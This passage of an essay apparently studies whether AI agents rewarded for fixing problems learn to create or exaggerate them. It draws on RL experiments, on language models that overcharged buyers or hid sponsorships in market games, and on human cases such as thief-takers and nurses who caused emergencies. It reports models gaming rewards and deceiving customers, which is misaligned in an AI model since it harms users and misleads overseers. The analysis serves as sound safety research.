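A designer could also remove the incentive without setting γ to 0, by making the agent lose as much reward for failing as it gains for the fix, similar to potential-based shaping. If the first attempt also received a bonus of α·r₁, the coefficient of r₁ in the total would become 1 + α(1 − γ), which is positive at any discount factor.

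### Crediting only the correction

The later *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the separation more explicit by alternating between two kinds of training. In the first, a model solves math problems and earns reward for correct answers. The program saves wrong answers to problems that the model gets right about a third to two thirds of the time. After every five rounds, the model rereads some of these problems with its own wrong solutions, and for each one writes an analysis of what went wrong and then a corrected solution.

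The reward for this exercise depends on whether the corrected solution is right, but training applies it only to the words of the analysis, not to the corrected solution or the original mistake. The model made that mistake in an earlier round and earned nothing for it then. A good correction therefore does not reward the error that made it possible.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on five math benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 77.8%, compared with 76.4%. The smaller model's success rate at correcting its saved mistakes also rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0%, and the larger model's from 15.2% to 31.9%. So, at least in mathematics, a model can learn to correct errors without getting credit for making them.

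This is harder to do with a server agent. Li and colleagues can save a wrong answer and present it again later, because a math problem stays the same. The engineer would need to restore the server to its state just before the repair and train the agent from there, which she could do in a simulator. But on a live server, the agent that repairs a fault has often been running the server since before the fault began.

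### Agents that recover from mistakes

An agent that takes many actions has more chances to make a mistake and undo it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning in identical situations. They used two tasks where they could measure the quality of each action. One was FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The other was a programming task in which automatic tests could score the code from each of several turns.

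In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better action only 42.8% of the time in the game and 46.8% of the time in programming. When the researchers inserted a wrong action and compared how the two versions responded, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also completed the game from 51.3% of these error states, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. In programming, the trained model succeeded from 38.5% of error states and the untrained model from 22.9%.

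The trained model had therefore become better at recovering from errors without becoming better at avoiding them. In programming, the quality of individual steps even declined during training, while the reward for the finished task rose. This somewhat resembles erring first and fixing later, but Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the final result in the main experiments. The agent therefore earned nothing extra for fixing a mistake, and a mistake it could still correct did little to reduce its reward. Some of the low-scoring code may also have been useful, for example if the agent ran an incomplete program to see what happened.

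The number of turns matters for the same reason. With plenty of turns, the trained model was much more successful than the untrained one, but with few turns its advantage shrank or disappeared, and on some tasks it did worse. Under a tight limit, the agent has no time to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the limit during training, which improved success across different limits and reduced the decline in step quality. In FrozenLake, they could also calculate exactly how much each action helped or hurt the agent's chances, and rewarding actions by that value made the agent more reliable when turns were scarce. On a task without exact values, methods that gave more detailed credit to individual steps did no better than rewarding the final result.

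Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the recovery figures don't show how often the agent would have caused them. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding and heating an egg. A program with access to the full state of the house could calculate the shortest route to finishing the task. The paper defined a pivotal mistake as an action that made this shortest route longer or made the task impossible.

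Across three models, 59% of failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering. The researchers replayed 72 of these failures to compare prevention with repair. Without any help, 8% of the replays succeeded. The success rate rose to 59% when the researchers replaced the first pivotal mistake with the right action, and to 58% when they left the mistake in place but chose the right actions for the next two turns.

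Preventing a mistake and quickly repairing it were almost equally good for finishing the task, so a reward for the final result would barely distinguish between them. Even a small extra reward for visible repairs could then make the mistake worthwhile. This depends on mistakes being easy to undo, as they often are in a simulated kitchen. An outage, by contrast, has already harmed the company by the time the agent fixes it.

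He and colleagues used a larger model to identify likely mistakes in an agent's runs, name a better action for each, and suggest what to do over the next few turns. One part of the training taught the agent to avoid the mistake, and another taught it to recover afterward. Their 8-billion-parameter agent recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as one trained by the standard version of this method. The recovery training gave no credit to the mistake, much as in Li and colleagues' method.

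A higher recovery rate alone can't show whether an agent creates problems. Suppose a server agent causes 10 faults in a quarter and repairs 6 of them, a recovery rate of 60%. After more training, it causes 40 in a quarter and repairs 36, a rate of 90%. It leaves four faults unrepaired in both quarters, but it causes 30 more in the second. At 5 points per repair, the approval it earns for repairs rises from 30 points to 180. Creating problems can also raise the recovery rate, because an agent that causes its own faults can choose ones it knows how to fix.

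None of these studies documents a model that damaged something in order to earn a reward for repairing it, but their measurements could miss one. The 59% figure from He and colleagues covers only failed runs, so it excludes runs in which an agent breaks something and fixes it in time to succeed. He and colleagues' definition of a pivotal mistake applies equally well to successful runs, so researchers could use it to count the faults an agent causes in all its runs, before and after training it to recover.

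## Experts who decide how much of their own service is needed

Doctors decide how much treatment a patient needs, and many of them earn money by providing it. The patient often can't tell whether the treatment was necessary, even after recovering, which makes medical care what economists call a credence good. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how much supplier-induced demand this allows. They can count the operations a surgeon performs but seldom know how many were necessary.

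### Income against discomfort

In 1974 the economist Robert Evans proposed that doctors want income but dislike pushing unnecessary care on their patients. Thomas McGuire and Mark Pauly developed this into a more general model in 1991. In their model, the doctor adds needless treatments until the extra income no longer makes up for the extra discomfort.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A doctor has N patients a year who each need one treatment, and she talks some of them into a total of I needless treatments. She earns a fee f for every treatment, and her satisfaction is

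ln(f(N + I)) − I²/2200

The logarithm means that extra income matters less to the doctor the more she already earns. The second term is her discomfort, which grows faster the more she misleads people. With 100 patients, her satisfaction is highest at 10 needless treatments. With only 80 patients, she needs the money more, and her satisfaction is highest at about 12. The rate of needless treatment rises from 10 to 15 per 100 patients, although she replaces only two of the 20 treatments she lost.

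A higher fee makes each needless treatment more profitable, but it also makes the doctor richer and so less willing to put up with the discomfort. In this example, the two effects cancel exactly. In practice, the balance depends partly on how much of the doctor's income comes from that fee. Doctors who work mainly for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, may provide more care to make up for a cut in its fees. Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, usually accounts for a smaller part of a doctor's practice. *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives this as the reason lower Medicaid fees seem to reduce treatment instead.

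Reinforcement learning has no such logarithm, so the server agent gains as much from its tenth repair in a month as from its first. Evidence on how doctors respond to fees is therefore more relevant to AI agents than evidence on how doctors respond to a fall in income.

### What doctors did when births and fees changed

US fertility fell between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer births to attend. They also earned more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1996) used this period to test whether doctors induce demand when their income falls. They compared changes within each state, using nationally representative records of individual births. Caesareans became more common where fertility fell and seemed to become less common where it rose. A 10% drop in fertility was associated with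 an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean.

This effect is small compared with the overall rise in caesareans. Caesareans went from 5.5% of US deliveries in 1970 to 24% in 1989, according to Keeler and Brodie's *Economic Incentives in the Choice between Vaginal Delivery and Cesarean Section*. Even a 20% fall in fertility would account for only 1.2 of those 18.5 percentage points.

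A fall in fertility can also change which women give birth. For example, if families have fewer children, a larger share of births are first births, which may be more likely to need surgery. Gruber and Owings checked several alternative explanations, and the correlation remained. But between 1989 and 1996, fertility fell by another 10.1% and caesarean rates fell by 13.3%. One proposed explanation is that managed care, in which insurers control treatment and its cost, had by then removed much of the financial reason to operate.

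Medicare provided a cleaner test of fees in 1997, when it merged the regions it used to adjust doctors' payments. Fees changed by different amounts in different places, for reasons that had little to do with the local patients. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) found that a 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more than services over which doctors have less discretion. The estimated effects on patients' health were small, though not very precise.

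Fees also seem to affect which treatment a doctor chooses. Coey (2015), in *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, compared private insurance plans that paid doctors different amounts for the same services. Heart attack patients were more likely to have invasive treatment if their plan paid more for it, even after he adjusted in detail for diagnosis and provider. Fees may have a more modest effect on caesareans. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, which reanalysed the data behind the Medicaid finding, attributes much of the original effect to coincidental trends. It concludes that paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raises the rate by about one percentage point.

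None of these fee studies shows that doctors misled anyone. A surgeon who earns more per cataract operation may work longer hours and treat people who already wanted the operation. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) dealt with this by studying mothers who were themselves doctors and so harder to mislead. They identified these mothers by matching California birth records to a list of the state's practising physicians. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and their choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only a quarter of the gap.

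Obstetricians had different financial incentives in California hospitals that belonged to health maintenance organisations, which both insure and treat patients. Johnson and Rehavi found that these incentives had a large effect on caesareans among mothers who were not doctors and little effect among those who were. The doctors also had better health outcomes. They might have been less willing to have surgery, but that would not explain why the incentives affected them less. The difference is fairly strong evidence of induced demand, because money mattered mainly where the patient knew less. However, this does not apply to every kind of informed patient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that medical knowledge has only limited effects.

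### Why regional comparisons mislead

Much of the older research compared regions. Places with more surgeons may have more operations per person because the surgeons create demand, or because surgeons moved to where people needed surgery. To account for the second possibility, researchers used two-stage least squares. They predicted the number of doctors in each area from things that should attract doctors without affecting patients' need for care, such as how pleasant the area is. Then they checked whether areas with a higher predicted number used more care.

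David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied this standard test to obstetricians in *Physician-induced demand for childbirths* (1994). The result implied that a larger supply of obstetricians leads to more births. Obstetricians can influence how a baby is delivered but have little effect on whether a couple conceives, so the test was almost certainly detecting something else. Women may travel to give birth where the obstetricians are, and places pleasant enough to attract doctors may also attract young couples.

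Doctors may still induce demand, but the result means that a regional study of knee operations, for example, could find the same pattern even if they didn't. A more sophisticated statistical method doesn't necessarily fix this problem. Studies of changes within the same place avoid the most obvious version of it, since a state's climate and hospitals change little from year to year.

A company that wants to know whether its server agent causes outages would have a similar difficulty. Servers under the agent's control may fail more often than other servers because the company gave the agent its worst machines. The company could use Dranove and Wehner's approach and repeat the comparison with faults the agent could not have caused, such as power cuts at the data centre. If the agent appears to cause those too, the company should not trust the comparison.

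### Customers with a known problem

Field experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because the researchers know in advance what the customer needs. In *Health services as credence goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended unnecessary treatment. Dentists with spare capacity recommended it more often, as the model of income and discomfort predicts. Dentists overall recommended it less often when the patient appeared to have higher social status, at least when he gave only standard information about his teeth. Signalling that he knew more made no significant difference.

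Some of these dentists may have honestly misjudged the tooth, a possibility that an experiment on computer repair handles better. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance. It was more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would reimburse the cost, mainly because shops replaced parts that still worked and charged for more hours than they had spent. Incompetence can't explain the difference, because it would affect both groups of customers.

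For *What drives taxi drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues had assistants take 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as passengers who knew the city and its fares to different degrees. How drivers cheated depended on what the passenger seemed unlikely to notice. They took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route, and were more likely to inflate the bill for those who seemed not to know the fare system.

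These sellers mostly exaggerated problems or added needless work. The studies contain little evidence that anyone deliberately made a customer ill or broke a machine to sell the treatment or repair. An unnecessary filling or caesarean does harm a healthy body, but the harm is a side effect of selling the treatment, not a way to create demand for another one.

These study designs could easily have missed more elaborate schemes, since a dentist has little opportunity to carry one out on a test patient who leaves after one appointment. They also provide little evidence about neglected prevention, which would take years of records to detect. For an agent rewarded for solving problems, the evidence from human experts gives more reason to worry about false alarms and unnecessary work than about sabotage.

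### Language models as sellers

In two recent sets of experiments, language models play the sellers in a market game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter designed for people in 2011. Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small. Four sellers set prices and can diagnose each problem perfectly. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either kind of problem, while a basic one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A buyer whose problem is solved gets 10 minus the price, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

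Suppose the thorough treatment is priced at 8. A seller who gives it for a big problem earns 2, while one who gives the basic treatment and still charges 8 earns 6. The most profitable fraud is therefore to leave big problems unsolved, which is the opposite of doing needless work. But sellers could also charge for the thorough treatment when the problem was small, which is a form of reporting a false problem.

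Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the seller. In one version of the game, a liability rule forced the seller to solve every problem, so exaggerating small problems became the main way to cheat. The model always charged the higher price when it was given no goal or was told to maximise the seller's earnings. When told to care only about fairness, it charged the honest price 98% of the time.

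Under this rule, the model overcharged 92% of the time even when instructed to maximise the total payoff of seller and buyer. A false bill moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total, so this goal gives no reason to avoid it. Only 15 to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge across the versions of the game, although about 30% cheated at least one buyer.

Erlei also had the model deal with human buyers on behalf of human sellers, whose real earnings were at stake. Without special rules, sellers earned more than in the market with only human participants, but buyers lost more than the sellers gained. Most human sellers still let the model make their decisions when they could. When buyers could see which goal a seller had given the model, the share choosing a self-interested goal fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing to maximise the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.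 This disclosure is possible when the goal is a sentence in a prompt, but a goal learned through training is much harder to show to a customer.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Some markets lasted 16 rounds, which gave buyers a chance to learn, but they mostly learned to buy when prices were low and did little to punish cheating. The table compares the sellers' behaviour with that of people in the 2011 study, in markets with no special rules and no way to recognise a seller from an earlier round.

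| Seller | Left a big problem unsolved | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|
| People (2011 study) | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% |

Whether a language model seems less honest than people therefore depends on which study's human sellers it is compared with, since those in Erlei's single-round game overcharged far less than those in the 2011 study. The effect of the instructions is much clearer, since a sentence in the prompt moved GPT-5.1 from almost universal cheating to almost none. Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

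In the longer games, the instruction to be fair also often led sellers to give the thorough treatment for small problems. For example, if a basic treatment is priced at 4, the buyer gains 6 and the seller 2. If the seller gives a thorough treatment priced at 8, each gains 2. The outcome is more equal, but the seller has done needless work and the buyer is worse off. A well-meant goal can thus reward overtreatment if it is based on the gap between two people's gains instead of what the customer needs.

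### Sponsors and unnecessary recommendations

A commercial assistant may have a less explicit conflict of interest than these sellers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) suggesting that they favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight in more than 50% of trials, even though another flight cost almost half as much. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to poorer ones (48.6%).

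Another test is closer to needless work. A user asked for help with a maths problem, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote paid study services when necessary for the user's benefit. All the models tried to solve the problem themselves. Most then recommended a service, though the user no longer needed it. Gemini 3 Pro did so 31% of the time. In a test with a harmful sponsor, GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans in 71% of trials.

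These results show more about how models respond to a company's suggestion than about how they respond to money. When Wu and colleagues varied the airline's commission, larger commissions did not consistently lead to more sponsored recommendations, though some models already recommended sponsors so often that the rate could hardly rise. The models didn't lie about the flights, but in about 65% of the cases where they brought up a sponsored flight, they left out that the airline was a sponsor.

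A customer can sometimes counter the effect fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsors in every one. The exception was the harmful product, where comparing alternatives offers little protection. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that general assistants tend to side with the buyer and make weak salespeople unless a merchant gives them a separate commercial role. Such assistants may, for example, show a customer rival brands or admit that no product meets the customer's needs. How readily the models exploit customers therefore seems to depend heavily on whose interests their instructions tell them to serve.

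Models can also generate extra work when nobody pays for it. In a 2025 field experiment at a hospital in Sichuan, China, Chen and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings to its comments on medicines. The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up testing.

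About 17% of patients with access to the chatbot used it. Among all patients the hospital offered it to, the share of visits with a test rose by 2.7 percentage points from about 23%, and the share with a prescription fell by 4.6 points from about 87%. The chatbot's developer earned nothing from the tests. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a bad recommendation about a medicine could get developers into trouble, while an unnecessary test would cost only the patient and the health system. When they put the same questions to six widely used models, each recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time.

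They could not tell how many of the extra tests were unnecessary, and some may have helped. But a similar imbalance appeared in *SycoEval-EM* (2026), where simulated emergency patients pressed models for inappropriate care. The models gave in to requests for CT scans 44.0% of the time and to requests for opioids 27.2% of the time. One suggested reason is that the harm from an opioid is more vivid and immediate than the diffuse, later harm from a needless scan.

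Under step approval, ordering one more test nearly always looks reasonable, so a supervisor who scores the server agent's diagnostic checks one by one could easily approve them all. The agent would then learn to run far more checks than the servers need, even if no check earned a special bonus and nobody wanted to sell anything.

### What holds an expert back

In the model of income and discomfort, conscience keeps a doctor from selling every patient a second treatment. Laboratory evidence also supports this part of the theory. The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money* describes an experiment by Heike Hennig-Schmidt, Reinhard Selten and Daniel Wiesen in which medical students chose how much care to provide. Both the payment scheme and the patients' health affected their choices. Chen and Lakdawalla estimated that a 1% rise in price led the same doctor to increase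 care by 0.6% to 1.1%, depending on the patient's social status and share of the cost. They interpret this as a balance between profit and altruism, with doctors giving altruism more weight when patients are poorer or face higher costs.

Overtreatment also has causes other than money. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, ran an experiment with prospective physicians and attributed 57% of the motive to money and 43% to other causes. Changing how physicians are paid would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved, and the hospital chatbot example points to the same conclusion.

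For the server agent, an aversion to causing outages would work like the engineer's penalty for neglect. But the aversion could be much weaker than the penalty and still work, because it applies every time, even when the engineer doesn't notice.

Language models have learned a lot about professional ethics, and developers train them to be honest and helpful, so they may have some equivalent of this norm. The market games suggest that any such norm is easy to override. It's hard to imagine one added sentence turning a surgeon from almost never cheating her patients to almost always doing so. Wu and colleagues found more resistance in some models. Without its extended reasoning mode, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights much less often when given explicit instructions about whose interests to serve, even when those instructions favoured the company. But GPT-5.1 recommended them more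 often in most cases, including when it was told to serve only the customer.

Training may weaken such a norm more than a prompt does. None of these experiments trained a model on its earnings as a seller. If they had, the model would have earned less for each honest diagnosis than for a dishonest one, and training would have made honesty less likely. Fees may also weaken a doctor's conscience over a career, but they don't adjust her dispositions after every patient. Unless the designer first removes the reward for creating problems, an agent's aversion to creating them would have to withstand training that reinforces the opposite.

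*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the professional duty on the developer instead of the model. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. On this account, a developer that lets its interest in engagement shape a system at users' expense breaches its duty of loyalty, even if no one is harmed. Correcting the system's behaviour can improve its answers, but the developer still has the same conflict of interest when it makes its next decision. One proposed remedy is independent review of how developers train and evaluate their systems. For the server agent, a reviewer might start with the contract, because a vendor that charges for each incident the agent resolves has a reason to overlook any increase in incidents, however well it trained the agent.

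## Professionals who caused the emergencies they were rewarded for handling

The dentists and computer repairers in the field experiments exaggerated problems or added needless work. A few people in other trades have gone further and caused the emergencies they were rewarded for handling. Most of what we know about them comes from prosecutions, which can show how this happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the staged emergencies that were mistaken for real ones.

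### London's thief-takers

In eighteenth-century England, the victims of a crime usually had to find and prosecute the offender themselves, and often they didn't. In 1692 Parliament began paying £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. It later extended the reward to cover convictions of burglars, coiners and others. Between 1720 and 1752, with some gaps, the Crown added £100 for convictions for street robbery in and around London.

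These were large sums, since an artisan family spent about £40 a year, according to Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*. The government also paid them reliably. In the years Clayton and Shoemaker sampled, it paid the £40 for 94.7% of defendants fully convicted of the main qualifying offences at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

Rewards for catching thieves encouraged thief-takers, private operators who collected the rewards and often returned stolen goods for a fee. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, helped prosecute as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. Some thief-takers, including Wild, became "thief-makers", who staged crimes and had innocent men convicted. Judges normally divided each reward among everyone who had helped, typically about seven people, including the victim, the witnesses and whoever made the arrest. A gang that staged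 a robbery could fill most of these roles itself and keep more of the money.

In the early 1750s, Stephen McDaniel's gang fabricated crimes and collected rewards for solving them. According to the history site London Lives, McDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones falsely accused Joshua Kidden of robbing Jones. Kidden insisted he was innocent, and even the prison chaplain believed him, but the authorities hanged him in February 1754.

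That August, a high constable named Joseph Cox exposed the gang at a court in Kent, where its members were prosecuting two men for another robbery. The £100 rewards had ended by then, so two convictions would have brought in £80. An equal split among the four men Cox arrested would have given each £20, about half a year's expenses for an artisan family.

The gang escaped notice partly because the courts were credulous during a panic about crime. It also seems to have avoided the Old Bailey and taken its cases outside London, where judges presumably knew less about its members. But some officials probably knew what was going on. McDaniel and Berry had been involved in a similar scandal in 1747, and some evidence suggests that both later worked for Henry Fielding, the magistrate who founded London's first detective force, the Bow Street Runners. The historian Ruth Paley argues that officials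 tolerated thief-takers because acting against them risked exposing corruption throughout the system.

In 1756 juries convicted the four men of conspiracy, and McDaniel, Berry and Jones of murdering Kidden. The authorities never carried out the death sentences, possibly because of doubts about whether perjury could count as murder, and put the three in the pillory instead.

Historians disagree about how common thief-making was. Paley thinks corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker think nobody can estimate how many thief-takers were corrupt, and they found little evidence of widespread corruption outside the famous scandals. In the records they studied from 1728 to 1733, 91.5% of the people who shared in a reward did so at only one session of the court. Most were victims or witnesses, not professionals. This is little evidence of whether the few who collected rewards repeatedly were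 honest, but it suggests that rewards mostly went to people who didn't make a business of creating crimes.

### The 1816 scandal and the end of fixed rewards

The £40 rewards continued after the McDaniel scandal. Clayton and Shoemaker found that an average of about 117 were paid each year in the two earlier periods they sampled, the later of which ended in 1752. By the early 1780s, the average had risen to about 300.

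In 1816 a police officer, George Vaughan, stood trial for arranging a burglary. The *Newgate Calendar*, a collection of crime reports reproduced on the website Ex-Classics, describes the scheme. An accomplice recruited five people, one of them aged 13, to break into a house in Hoxton. Vaughan paid for the plan and supplied the tools, and another accomplice kept the owner away. Vaughan and a third man then arrived and arrested the burglars. Five convictions at £40 each would have brought in £200 in rewards. The scheme came out when the recruiter gave evidence and one of the others confessed. The court sentenced Vaughan and two accomplices to five years in prison.

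The robbery Kidden was tried for never happened, so a careful enough trial might have cleared him. The Hoxton burglary did happen, and checking that a crime had taken place and that the right people were under arrest would not have exposed Vaughan. Exposing him required asking where the plan and the tools came from. The engineer would have the same difficulty with a server agent that installed a faulty setting and later removed it.

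A parliamentary committee then investigated the reward system. According to Hansard's *Police of the Metropolis*, a record of the Commons debate on the committee's 1817 report, there had been three trials in the previous year for conspiracies to obtain rewards. The committee's witnesses all wanted the rewards abolished. Officers also routinely swore that people were vagrants, for 10 shillings each. The money was so easy to earn that some officers wondered whether this paid better than catching felons.

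Henry Grey Bennet, the MP who chaired the committee, introduced a bill to abolish the rewards in March 1818. In his speech, also recorded in Hansard, he said that officers left young offenders at large until they were "worth their weight", meaning until their crimes were serious enough to earn the £40 reward. If so, the reward encouraged officers to neglect prevention as well as to stage crimes. This is the hardest of his accusations to check, partly because he was arguing for a bill and partly because an officer who ignores a young pickpocket leaves no record of his reasons.

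Bennet also said that McDaniel had admitted supplying the evidence against 70 people who were convicted. He did not say how many of them were innocent.

The rewards made honest prosecutions harder too. Lawyers routinely asked witnesses what they would gain from a conviction. Bennet said that clearly guilty people sometimes went free because witnesses were reluctant to face such questions.

He proposed instead to pay the expenses of prosecutors and witnesses in all felony cases, at the judge's discretion, whether or not the defendant was convicted, so that a conviction would earn nothing extra. He would have kept the £40 for the estates of people killed while pursuing highwaymen, a kind of death nobody was likely to stage.

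Parliament abolished the fixed rewards that year. Clayton and Shoemaker found that the three main rewardable offences fell from 10.5% of Old Bailey trials in the ten years before to 6.8% in the ten years after. The number of such prosecutions still rose slightly, because prosecutions for all crimes were growing quickly.

The fall in their share could mean fewer staged crimes, or fewer prosecutions by genuine victims. The £100 rewards suggest that the second effect was substantial. The number of people tried for highway robbery in London was more than two-thirds higher while those rewards were on offer than just before and after. The Crown tended to offer them when robbery seemed to be increasing, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. But rewards seem to have prompted a good deal of useful work, and some of that work probably stopped when the rewards ended.

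### Rats' tails and the cobra story

Rat catchers in colonial Hanoi did something much like leaving young thieves alone until they were worth £40. In 1902 the French administration offered a bounty for dead rats and accepted their tails as proof. According to the historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial records, officials began to notice live rats without tails. Rat catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Inspectors also found people raising rats on the outskirts of the city, and the administration dropped the bounty. Some chemical factories later responded similarly to payments for destroying a waste gas.

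A similar story about cobras is better known. In the usual version, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred them for the money, and the breeders released their stock when the payments stopped. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in a 2001 book, and many people now call this kind of failure the "cobra effect". But nobody seems to have produced a record of it from the time, so the Hanoi bounty is a much better example.

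### Firefighters who set fires

Thief-takers were rewarded with money, but many firefighters who set fires earn little or nothing from putting them out. Investigators usually attribute the fires to excitement or a wish to use training or look like a hero. The problem is familiar enough in the United States that the U.S. Fire Administration published a special report on it, *Firefighter Arson* (2003).

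Setting a fire is easy, and firefighters know better than most people how fires spread and what investigators look for. A crew that arrives quickly and works well deserves the same praise whatever started the fire, so a chief who judges only the response has no reason to suspect anyone. Suspicion tends to arise after a series of unexplained fires or when someone talks.

The most widely quoted estimate of how often this happens comes from the National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC), which represents American volunteer firefighters. Its *Firefighter Arson* says media reports suggest there are likely more than 100 arrests a year, among over a million firefighters. The web page for the NVFC's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) gives the same figure without the "likely".

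That is about one arrest a year for every 10,000 firefighters, but it isn't the rate at which firefighters create work for themselves. Some of those arrested may be innocent, and others may have wanted insurance money or revenge. The figure also leaves out firefighters whose fires were mistaken for accidents. It is hard to say whether one in 10,000 is high without the arrest rate for other people of the same age and sex.

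In some cases money was a motive. In June 2002 Leonard Gregg, a part-time firefighter in Arizona, started a fire because he wanted paid work on a fire crew. It merged with another fire, and together they burned more than 460,000 acres and destroyed over 400 buildings. Gregg pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In 2017 police in Ragusa, Sicily, accused 15 volunteer firefighters of setting fires and having friends report false emergencies so that they could collect the roughly €10 an hour they earned when called out. Officials had become suspicious because the group answered about 120 calls in a period when other groups answered about 40. False alarms paid the same as real fires, and they are less dangerous and leave less evidence of a crime.

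Ending per-call pay would remove the incentive in the Sicilian case, but it would not stop an unpaid volunteer who sets fires because he enjoys fighting them.

### Nurses who caused cardiac arrests

Niels Högel, a German nurse, is the clearest case of someone who caused emergencies without being paid for them. He worked at a hospital in Oldenburg from 1999 to 2002 and at another in nearby Delmenhorst from 2003 to 2005. DW reports that he injected patients with drugs to stop their hearts, then tried to resuscitate them to win admiration. Many of them died. In June 2019, a court convicted him of 85 murders (Euronews, 2019).

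His colleagues thought he was very good in a crisis. They nicknamed him "resuscitation Rambo", and a former colleague said he pushed everyone else aside when a patient needed reviving. Less experienced doctors said they were glad to have him there. This is quite close to step approval, because the people around him judged how well he handled each emergency, not how many of his patients survived. Counting the deaths during his shifts would have given a very different impression. But many intensive care patients are already close to death, so no single cardiac arrest looked especially suspicious.

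Some people at Oldenburg became uneasy about him, but the hospital let him leave with a good reference, and he continued killing in Delmenhorst. In 2005 a colleague there caught him giving a patient a drug that no doctor had prescribed. The full scale of the killings emerged only years later, after investigators had exhumed more than 130 bodies. He stood trial in 2018 and 2019 for 100 deaths, and the court acquitted him of 15 for lack of evidence. The true number of victims may be higher, because investigators could not test patients who had been cremated.

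Praise may not have been his only motive. According to DW, prosecutors said he acted to show off his skills or out of boredom, while Euronews reports that he enjoyed the feeling of being able to resuscitate people. Less impressed colleagues might have weakened the incentive if he mainly wanted admiration, but their opinion would have mattered much less if he mainly enjoyed the resuscitation itself. The evidence doesn't really show which motive was stronger, since much of it depends on his own account.

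Richard Angelo, a nurse on Long Island, said after his arrest in 1987 that he had felt inadequate, so he had wanted to cause patients some difficulty and then step in and look as though he knew what he was doing. A patient who survived one of his injections had called for help, and a laboratory test then found the drug he had injected. A jury convicted Angelo of killing four patients.

Neither nurse was paid per resuscitation, so a payment reform like the one in 1818 would not have changed what they gained. The distinction between money and praise does not apply to the server agent, because it receives the engineer's admiration as a score.

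Högel alone murdered 85 people, so the total number of victims could be substantial even if almost no nurses do what he did.

### Ransomware responders

In 2025 US prosecutors charged cybersecurity professionals with carrying out ransomware attacks, the kind of attack they were supposed to help companies handle. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which responds to such attacks. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, which negotiates with the attackers on a victim's behalf.

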